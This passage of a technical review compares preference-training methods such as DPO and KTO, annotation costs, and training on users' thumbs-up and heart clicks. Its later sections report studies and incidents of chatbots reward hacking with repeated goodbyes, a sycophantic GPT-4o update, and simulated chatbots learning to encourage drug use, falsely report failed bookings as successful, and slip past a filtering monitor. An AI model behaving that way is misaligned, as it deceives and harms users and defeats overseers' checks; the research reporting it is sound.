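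KTO has no such stopping point. After the split, 60% of A's labels are desirable and 60% of B's are undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with equal weights, each KTO update makes A more likely relative to B, whichever response was more likely under the reference model. The proof assumes that A and B are the only possible responses and that the reference point stays fixed during the update.

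A ratio of 58 to 1 is small for whole responses, because two 200-token responses differ by that much if their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.02 nats. The theorem's condition may therefore hold often.

It is less clear whether DPO's behaviour is a fault. The KL penalty is meant to stop weak evidence from overriding the reference model, and a 60–40 split is weak evidence. DPO still moves the policy towards the majority's choice, by an amount that depends on the size of the majority. A developer who wants majority rule might still prefer KTO, but one who wants the model to reflect disagreement would not.

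The argument also depends on beta. DPO's best beta for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003. At that value, a 60–40 split would let the policy move 135 nats towards the majority response before stopping, so the reference model's preference would rarely decide the outcome. The best beta for APO-Zero, the pointwise method, was also 0.003. With that setting, a response 50 nats from the reference point still receives 99% of the maximum push, compared with less than 3% at a beta of 0.1. The weakening of the push far from the reference point, which is supposed to protect KTO from noise, therefore had little effect in the tuned APO-Zero unless its log-ratios reached several hundred nats.

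Noise alone can't explain why the two studies disagree, since both found their clearest differences on UltraFeedback. When Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B on Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of dialogue responses, KTO improved the win rate over the SFT model by only about half as much as DPO did. If noisy human preferences generally favoured KTO, we would expect it to do better than DPO on this dataset.

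Jung and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every method, with a learning rate that may have been too low for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues also used one learning rate for all methods but got the opposite ranking. A comparison with identical settings can still be unfair, because the settings favor whichever loss they happen to suit.

The Anthropic-HH experiment also suggests that a pointwise loss need not do worse than DPO on paired data. Plain binary cross-entropy did worse than DPO, as KTO had, but adding the reward shift improved it on both datasets and both models. With the shift, it did better than DPO for StableLM on Anthropic-HH and for Mistral on UltraFeedback. These results and the 2026 study suggest that the baseline against which a pointwise loss compares each response affects the quality of the trained model.

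### Training without SFT

KTO has a clearer advantage when a developer skips SFT and begins with a pretrained model. Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with and without a preceding SFT stage. They included CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT loss on the preferred response. These are the MT-Bench scores:

| Method | After SFT | Without SFT |
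|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 |

DPO and KTO perform about equally well after SFT. Without SFT, quality drops much more for DPO and IPO, whose losses depend only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, than for the other methods. A likely reason is that a pretrained model has not yet learned to write suitable responses, so it helps if the loss also depends on the shared level of the scores. KTO and CPO directly reward making the preferred response more likely, whereas the DPO and IPO losses can fall just because the rejected response becomes less likely.

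Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Llama models. Without SFT, DPO produced much longer, rambling responses that included made-up further turns of the conversation, while KTO kept responses at about the same length. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO.

Skipping SFT raised every method's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Saeidi and colleagues' four models scored 62.3 to 63.1 without SFT and 59.1 to 59.9 with it. The SFT model scored 60.9 before preference training, so that training lowered the score slightly, whichever loss they used.

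ORPO includes SFT in its loss but still does better with a separate SFT stage. In its original form, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, it had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then trained on ORPO's preference term alone, the win rate was 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. The strong ORPO scores in the eight-method comparison come from this modified version, which also had a tuned beta, so they don't show that ORPO as published beats DPO.

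A 2026 comparison gives another warning about ORPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models that had already learned to follow instructions. They used versions of UltraFeedback suited to each method and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. GPT-5.4-mini scored the results on MT-Bench:

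| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Each model was scored on only 80 turns, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Apart from ORPO's collapse on two models, training hardly changed the scores. The models had already been through extensive instruction training and may have had little left to learn from UltraFeedback. If so, the choice of loss would matter less than the choice of data.

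Sinha and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones using the models' internal activations. The classifier became more accurate after KTO, and less accurate after DPO on the Llama and Qwen models. KTO's MT-Bench scores were no better than DPO's, so the clearer internal distinction did not lead to better answers on this test.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' benchmarks also don't measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests or how varied its responses to one prompt are. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training pairs favour refusals. The ranking on Arena-Hard may not hold for safety or diversity, so a developer who cares about either has to test for it separately.

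### What split pairs can't test

The pointwise methods in these comparisons were trained on preference pairs split into separate good and bad responses. This is a fair way to compare losses on the same data, but it makes the labels unusually uniform. Every prompt has one desirable and one undesirable response, so the shared level of the two scores carries no information. A pointwise loss still has to adjust that level, which is a disadvantage with no offsetting benefit here.

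Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users can indicate how good a response is in absolute terms. If every recorded response to a prompt is bad, the model should make all of them less likely. In a second theorem, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference between them unchanged, but changes how much people value each response if their reference point stays fixed. Neither comparisons nor labels made from them can reveal that change.

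Splitting pairs also avoids the imbalances of natural labels, but it adds false labels. These effects work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether results on split pairs overstate or understate how well KTO would do on natural labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to natural data by keeping only one response from each prompt, but the labels still came from comparisons with the responses they had removed. A more direct test would have one group of annotators compare responses and another mark single responses to the same prompts as acceptable or not, then train DPO on the comparisons and KTO on the single-response labels.

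## How much feedback each method needs

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO expecting that plentiful binary labels would make up for the weaker signal in each one. This requires labels that cost less than comparisons and still carry enough signal to train on. The result of a test can depend on the unit used to measure dataset size, because one dataset can be half the size of another in one unit and the same size in a different unit.

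### Judgements, responses and time

A set of n judgements covers 2n responses if each judgement is a comparison of two responses, but only n if each is a label on one response.

| Dataset | Judgements | Responses generated | Responses in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs for DPO | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The same pairs, split into labels for KTO | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One labelled response kept from each pair | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
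| 1,000 responses, each labelled on its own | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the third row, the training set is half as large, but the annotators did just as much work because every remaining label came from a comparison.

KTO on 1,000 labeled responses takes about a quarter less computation than DPO on 1,000 pairs, even though it trains on half as many responses. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Counting a forward pass as one unit, DPO uses four units per response, three for the policy and one for the reference model. KTO uses about six, because it also runs a mismatched response through both models to estimate its reference point. The totals are 8,000 units for DPO and about 6,000 for KTO.

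Annotator time depends on how much there is to read. Suppose reading the prompt takes 20 seconds, reading each response takes 40 and deciding takes 10. Comparing two responses then takes 110 seconds and labelling one takes 70, so the time needed for 1,000 comparisons is enough for about 1,570 labels. With longer responses, the number of labels approaches 2,000. If the prompt is a long document to summarise, it approaches 1,000, since the annotator has to read the document either way.

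### What judgements cost

Some older crowdsourcing experiments bear on the cost of a label, because they timed a related choice, between comparing items and scoring them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one of two versions of each task. Workers either entered a number for every item or picked the larger of two. A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports these results, after converting the scores into comparisons so that the error rates measure the same thing:

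| Task | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring | Error, comparing | Error, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 6% | 17% |
| Age from photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 84 s | 144 s | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 316 s | 525 s | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 44% | 42% |
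| Relevance of search results | 105 s | 185 s | 31% | 35% |

For the last two tasks, which have no right answer, "error" means disagreement between workers.

Comparing items was faster than scoring them one at a time on all seven tasks, and more accurate on six. But the times are for whole tasks, and according to Shah and colleagues, the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared made half as many judgements. In that case, each comparison took between 11% less and 47% more time than scoring one item, so most of the apparent time saving comes from making fewer judgements.

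Converting people's scores into comparisons usually gave a higher error rate than asking them for comparisons directly. The two error rates would be the same if people compared items by scoring each one in their heads, so the difference suggests that they compare in some other way.

None of these tasks involved a language model's responses, and a thumbs-up should take less thought than a number between 0 and 100. The tagline task is probably the closest to judging a chatbot's writing. Workers on that task disagreed 44% of the time when they compared and 42% when they scored, where random answers would give 50%. The 2014 version gives 29% and 31% for the same task, so it is unclear which method led to less disagreement. Wang and colleagues' annotators, who judged actual model responses, agreed less on raw comparisons than on ratings, so a developer can't assume that comparisons will be less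 noisy.

The argument that single labels are easier to collect than pairs is stronger when no annotator is involved. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using an automatic toxicity detector, or a record of whether a support ticket was resolved. The ticket is the better example because it normally has only one outcome, which can label a response but not rank it against another. A detector that returns a score can rank two responses as easily as it can label one, so it makes pairs easy to collect too.

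### When comparing beats scoring

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* also examines whether scores or comparisons give better estimates for the same number of judgements. It assumes that every item has a true quality. Someone who scores an item reports its quality plus a random error. Someone who compares two items perceives the difference between their qualities plus a random error, and reports only which item seems better. This model of comparisons is Thurstone's, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed errors.

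With n judgements spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d scores, and the best achievable squared error per item is

> (standard deviation of scoring errors)² × d / n

For comparisons, the squared error per item is also proportional to d/n, multiplied by the variance of the comparison errors and by a factor that depends on how widely the items differ in quality. Since the squared error shrinks at the same rate for both forms of feedback, collecting more data doesn't change which form is better, at least once there is enough for the theorem to apply. The choice depends on how noisy each form is and on the spread of quality.

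The theorem doesn't establish where the crossover is. Shah and colleagues give bounds on the factor for comparisons, but even in the most favourable case these bounds run from 0.0002 to 80. Comparing is therefore certain to be better only if scoring errors are at least about nine times as large as comparison errors, and scoring is certain to be better only if scoring errors are at most about one-seventieth as large. For most annotators, the ratio presumably falls between these values.

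A simpler calculation is more useful for two responses of nearly equal quality. Suppose an annotator perceives the quality of each response with the same random error, whatever the question. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, then gives these figures for the gap in quality between responses A and B:

| Feedback on A and B | Judgements | Information about the gap |
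|---|---|---|
| Two scores | 2 | 100% |
| One comparison | 1 | 64% |
| Two labels, when each response has a 50% chance of approval | 2 | 64% |
| Two labels, when each has a 90% chance of approval | 2 | 34% |

For ordering two responses, two labels are therefore worth at most one comparison. The two labels cost about the same as the comparison if annotators spend most of their time reading, but twice as much if the developer pays per judgement. Labels are worth even less when almost every response gets the same one, and they require annotators to apply the same threshold to every response. If comparisons are less noisy than separate judgements, as most of the crowdsourcing tasks suggest, the calculation understates the value of comparisons.

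In a further test, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. Comparisons recovered the order better on all three tasks. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random) was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from scores. For piano notes it was 0.51 against 0.30, and for spelling mistakes 0.28 against 0.13. Comparisons also had the lower squared error for distances and notes. The two were level on spelling, the task where the raw error rates were closest.

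Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot that collects a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, then choosing which kind to use. A developer can do this for maths or factual questions, but matters of taste have no known answers, so the developer has to rely on agreement between annotators instead.

Comparisons can place items on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. A preference dataset has no such chain between prompts, so responses to different prompts can't be placed on one scale, however many pairs are added. Labels can do so if annotators apply the same standard to every prompt.

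### KTO with fewer examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues found some evidence that a two-valued signal is enough to train on. They gave an offline variant of PPO a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on six of seven Pythia and Llama models and fell behind on the largest, Llama-30B. However, these rewards came from comparisons, unlike a user's thumbs-up.

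*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests KTO on unpaired data by removing increasing shares of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them removed and all the undesirable ones kept, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs. This run used a higher weight of 13.33 on desirable examples to compensate for the imbalance. Removing undesirable responses instead showed a similar trend.

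Cutting 90% of the desirable responses from 1,000 pairs left KTO with 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable responses, 45% fewer examples than the original 2,000. This saves no judgements, because each of the 1,000 comparisons still contributes its undesirable response. Collecting the reduced dataset as separate labels would take 1,100 judgements, 100 more than the pairs took.

Beating DPO may also have been easy at this size. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with three other methods, preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If DPO had learned little from all the pairs, another method wouldn't need much data to match it.

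The second experiment trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which many prompts have several replies. One version of KTO used a single reply per prompt, which cut the number of training examples by 72%. For every 100 pairs that DPO saw, this version saw about 56 labelled replies. The win rates are against the replies that would have served as SFT targets:

| Model | Win rate | 90% confidence interval |
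|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before preference training | 52.5% | 48.8–56.2% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all replies | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the official chat version | 62.1% | 59.0–65.2% |

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO with one reply per prompt outperforms DPO, but the lead is 3.1 points and the two intervals mostly overlap. If the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for KTO or none. The data are also too imprecise to show whether KTO lost anything by using 72% fewer examples, since that difference is only 2.1 points.

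A third test used UltraFeedback and the Zephyr SFT model, and again kept one response from each pair. HumanEval, in the third column, tests how well a model writes code.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per pair | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 |

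This is the fairest of the three comparisons by number of judgements, because each pair gives DPO one preference judgement and KTO one label. KTO scored higher on three of the four benchmarks, by a wide margin on GSM8K. But the DPO model's beta was probably too high, so its scores are a poor guide to how well DPO could do with these pairs. It is more useful to compare KTO with itself at two data sizes. With half the examples, it kept 76% of its gain on GSM8K and 57% on BBH. The other half therefore still helped, although chance could account for part of either figure.

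Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't train DPO on similarly reduced data, either half the pairs or 28% of them. DPO might have lost just as little performance, in which case the datasets were redundant and either method could have used less data. Testing this would require training both methods on a series of growing subsets, tuning each one, and plotting the results against judgements, responses and annotator time.

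All three experiments take examples away from KTO, so they also don't test the original argument that a developer can collect far more labels than comparisons and that the extra labels will make up for the weaker signal. Testing it would mean giving KTO perhaps ten labels for every comparison that DPO gets. KTO's results with reduced data are encouraging, but they can't show where its improvement would level off as labels are added.

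### More pairs or better pairs

For DPO, the value of another pair depends on what the policy can already predict. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a training step raises a response's probability if its true chance of beating the responses it meets in the data is higher than the policy's log-ratios currently imply, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. The size of the change is proportional to this difference and to how often the response appears.

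Before training, the model's implied chance that one response beats another is always 50%. The egg response rated 8 might, for example, beat the one rated 4 in 90% of comparisons and the one rated 9 in 30%. The first training step makes it more likely if the dataset pairs it only with the 4, but less likely if the dataset pairs it only with the 9, even though it is a good answer. With equal numbers of both pairs, its true chance of winning is 60%, so it becomes slightly more likely. As training continues, the implied chance approaches the true one and the updates shrink, so further verdicts on the same responses change the model less and less.

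The theorem assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately. Kim and colleagues found that this was nearly true for a dataset with a single pair, except that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. After one training step on a larger dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities between responses, much as Razin and colleagues do. Extra pairs can therefore interfere with one another as well as add information.

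The theorem also helps explain why a few clear pairs can be as useful as many close ones. Under Bradley-Terry, annotators pick the better response 88% of the time if the two differ in reward by 2, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. To be reasonably confident of the direction (two standard errors from an even split), a developer needs about 3 verdicts on the first pair and about 400 on the second. Getting the second pair wrong does less harm. But most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so the individual verdicts in a large collection of close pairs are mostly noise, which DPO has to average out across similar prompts.

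When pairs are selected from a larger set of scored responses, the number of pairs understates how much feedback was used. UltraFeedback Binarized keeps only two of the four scored responses to each prompt, so a method that trains on it depends on twice as many scored responses as the dataset contains.

Collecting more judgements can't make up for missing responses. Kim and colleagues show that DPO's loss determines the policy only on the responses in the data. Even for those responses, it leaves an offset for each prompt undetermined, however many judgements are collected. A developer has to generate new responses to reach good answers that the dataset lacks, and Kim and colleagues recommend adding high-quality ones.

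With a fixed budget for comparisons, judging new pairs is usually better than collecting more opinions on old ones, unless disagreement between annotators is itself of interest. If a prompt has several responses, how the comparisons are spread among them also matters. For judgements that report the size of each difference, a formula in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* implies that spreading the comparisons over all six pairs of four responses gives a squared error 40% lower than comparing the responses in a chain (A with B, B with C and C with D). The paper conjectures that the same holds for ordinary comparisons.

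### The amount of SFT data

SFT imitates example responses and needs no judgements, so its data requirement is separate from that of the preference methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations), then applied each of their eight preference methods to every resulting model. With 5% to 10% of the conversations (roughly 10,000 to 21,000), the methods reached at least 95% of the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score they achieved with the full set.

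The experiment varied only the SFT data and drew the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so it is not evidence that 5% of the pairs would be enough. It also used settings tuned on the full SFT set, and retuning might have improved the results with less data. The methods differed more when SFT data was scarce. With 1% to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did best. With 3%, ASFT, which had come last in the full comparison, beat every other pointwise method as well as SimPO and ORPO.

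## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from real users

The practical case for KTO depends on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from chatbot users, rather than on labels derived from comparisons or ratings. Users click only when something prompts them to, and they decide for themselves what a click means, whereas annotators judge every response in a batch and follow written guidelines.

### Who clicks, and on what

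Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages received one. At that rate, it would take about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts in the paper's training set.

The other 99.9% of messages have no label. Han and colleagues count them as negative, so a user who got a good answer and closed the app produces the same label as one who was annoyed. To train KTO on such data with the class balance recommended in the KTO paper, a developer would have to weight each heart by about 1,000 to 1,500. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model on a sample in which 10% of the examples had hearts.

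Having both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons avoids treating silence as criticism, but the users who click them are still not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users respond when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites one deployed system where feedback implied that 34% of interactions were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. If both figures are right, users with a bad experience responded about 9.5 times as often as users with a good one. With equal weights, KTO follows the majority of clicks, so it would make a typical response from this system less likely even though most users were satisfied.

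Multiplying the weight of each thumbs-up by 9.5 would correct the bias only if it were the same for all types of interaction, but the same source reports that it differed between them by a factor of more than 28. BCO's reweighting balances good and bad labels across types of prompt, but it can't recover the opinions of satisfied users who didn't click.

Users also give many clicks for reasons other than the quality of the answer. At Meta, hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to the last message of a pleasant conversation. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

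The signal still contains useful information. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a cheerful user may be more likely both to press a heart and to come back.

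Users may also notice problems that an automatic judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of flawed responses made with and without naturally occurring user feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the flaw more often, yet language-model judges frequently preferred those made without it. This is stronger evidence for the value of users' knowledge than for the value of thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't identify what to fix.

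### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained their reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to predict from up to ten turns of conversation whether the last response would get a heart. They then used it to score the outputs of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured when it tested those versions. The reward model was therefore good at predicting hearts, at least for chatbots not trained to earn them.

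Next, Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against three reward models. The helpfulness and safety reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The reward model for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the Llama model. For each prompt, the Llama model generated four responses and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then tested each version with users on a million prompts.

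| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain on a base rate of 0.1% means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. This is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

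Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but both got worse in their table. They describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. A score 0.25 lower, however, means that an annotator would prefer the new response to the old one roughly 44% of the time, and a score 0.07 lower means 48%.

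Messages containing the word "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, particularly when the user's message was unclear. This was the clearest sign of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

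Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. If the extra messages containing "bye" still earned hearts at twice the normal rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, rather than the observed 28%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues also observed. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Whether a warmer tone is an improvement or another way of gaming the measure depends on what users want from the product, and we can't determine that from the rate of hearts alone.

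### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave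 a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Neither account shows how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. Measuring that would require comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the new signal, and OpenAI reports no such comparison. OpenAI also doesn't name the loss it used, so the episode is evidence about thumbs data as a source of feedback, not about KTO.

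The checks before release also missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the user results were positive. A developer who trains a model on approval and then measures success by approval is unlikely to notice that approval no longer reflects quality.

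### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what could happen if a developer relied on user approval alone. They simulated the users, since an experiment that might teach a chatbot to harm people would be hard to justify with real ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

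1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, who are played by another language model.
2. Each user rates the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on these labels, and the new version starts the next round.

Williams and colleagues built four settings, each with a weakness in how users give feedback. The chatbot learned to exploit each weakness within a few rounds.

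| Setting | Weakness in the feedback | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Users want support for a harmful habit | Encourage it, including drug use, theft and violence |
| Help with a booking | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk users out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who take the risk enjoy it and rate later messages higher | Leave out the dangers, so that more users take the risk |
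| Political questions | Users like agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into a "gameable" group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group who did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat everyone else properly.

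Keeping only the most extreme ratings may help give a small group this much influence. If 6.25% of all conversations count as thumbs-up, and every conversation with the gameable 2% is among them, that group supplies 32% of the positive examples. Real feedback may have a similar effect if the users who respond most warmly to flattery also click most often.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could identify gameable users from a stored profile that described them as gullible or dependent on it. In one variation, the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot still learned to use it. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

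Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation. The first was to mix safety data into every round of training, using comparisons from public datasets split into good and bad examples. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Those tests were already weak detectors, since many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original.

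They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using several different prompts. One version used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler tactic, although it had access to the failed tool calls and instructions to look for hidden errors. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

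The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it would. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and the booking tool failed every time. They also concede that users who take harmful risks wouldn't usually be happier as a result. A real developer would combine user approval with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did.

There is some evidence that users can approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the model, or act against the user's own values. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

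The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Users who had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't fit their values gave fewer thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A thumb can therefore reflect only the harms that users have noticed by the time they click.

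### Would pairs from the same users help?

Suppose the same users saw two responses to each prompt and picked one. The comparison would remove some of these faults and leave others.

| What affects the click | Would a comparison remove it? |
|---|---|
| The topic, or the stage of the conversation | Yes |
| How generous the user is | Yes |
| Whether the user bothers to respond | Partly, if the product asks users at random |
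| A liking for flattery | No |
| An error that the user can't see | No |
| Annoyance at a justified refusal | No, if the other response complies |

The first two are the same for both responses, so they cancel, as log Z(x) does. The last three are properties of the responses, so DPO would learn them from pairs as KTO learns them from labels.

Meta's "bye" problem may be mostly of the removable kind. Suppose any reply to a user's farewell has twice the average chance of a heart, whatever it contains, and the chatbot says "bye" only in such replies. Messages with "bye" will then get twice as many hearts as average, although the word caused none of them. A reward model can easily attribute the extra hearts to the word instead of the farewell. Han and colleagues compared four responses to the same prompt during training, but this doesn't correct the error, because the reward model gives a higher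 score to whichever response says "bye". A user choosing between two replies in the middle of a conversation would probably not choose the one that ended it.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single labels instead of pairs. They took public comparisons of helpfulness, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it according to whether it had won. A model trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy was about 3% less accurate at picking the better response than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

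That result largely rules out the loss as the problem, but not the data. The winner or the loser of each pair was kept at random, so the prompt carried no information about the label, as it does to a large degree when the labels are hearts from real users.

Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge under any training method, because imperfect feedback causes it. They got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, from a method that only imitates the best-rated conversations. They didn't test a pairwise loss, but their argument still seems to hold for one in their therapy setting, since a user who rates encouragement highly would also choose it over an honest warning. If the prompt shows which users prefer encouragement, the policy that best fits the paired data encourages those users and warns the rest.

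Evidence from actual comparisons is mixed. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses and used it to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the same three kinds of harm. Selecting the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of harmful responses, whereas the thumbs data would suggest an increase. This isn't a clean comparison of pairs with thumbs, because the prompts were artificial and the preference model's training had aims beyond pleasing users.

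OpenAI's experience is a little more discouraging. Its user tests generally include side-by-side choices as well as thumbs ratings, and the results for the GPT-4o update looked positive overall. OpenAI doesn't report the side-by-side results separately, so they may have been less favourable than the rest.

Meta's later work relies mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They considered user signals too noisy to be the main reward, even after extensive filtering. They tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but used only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continuing, and only to help select responses for supervised fine-tuning. They regard using such signals in reinforcement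 learning as an open problem.

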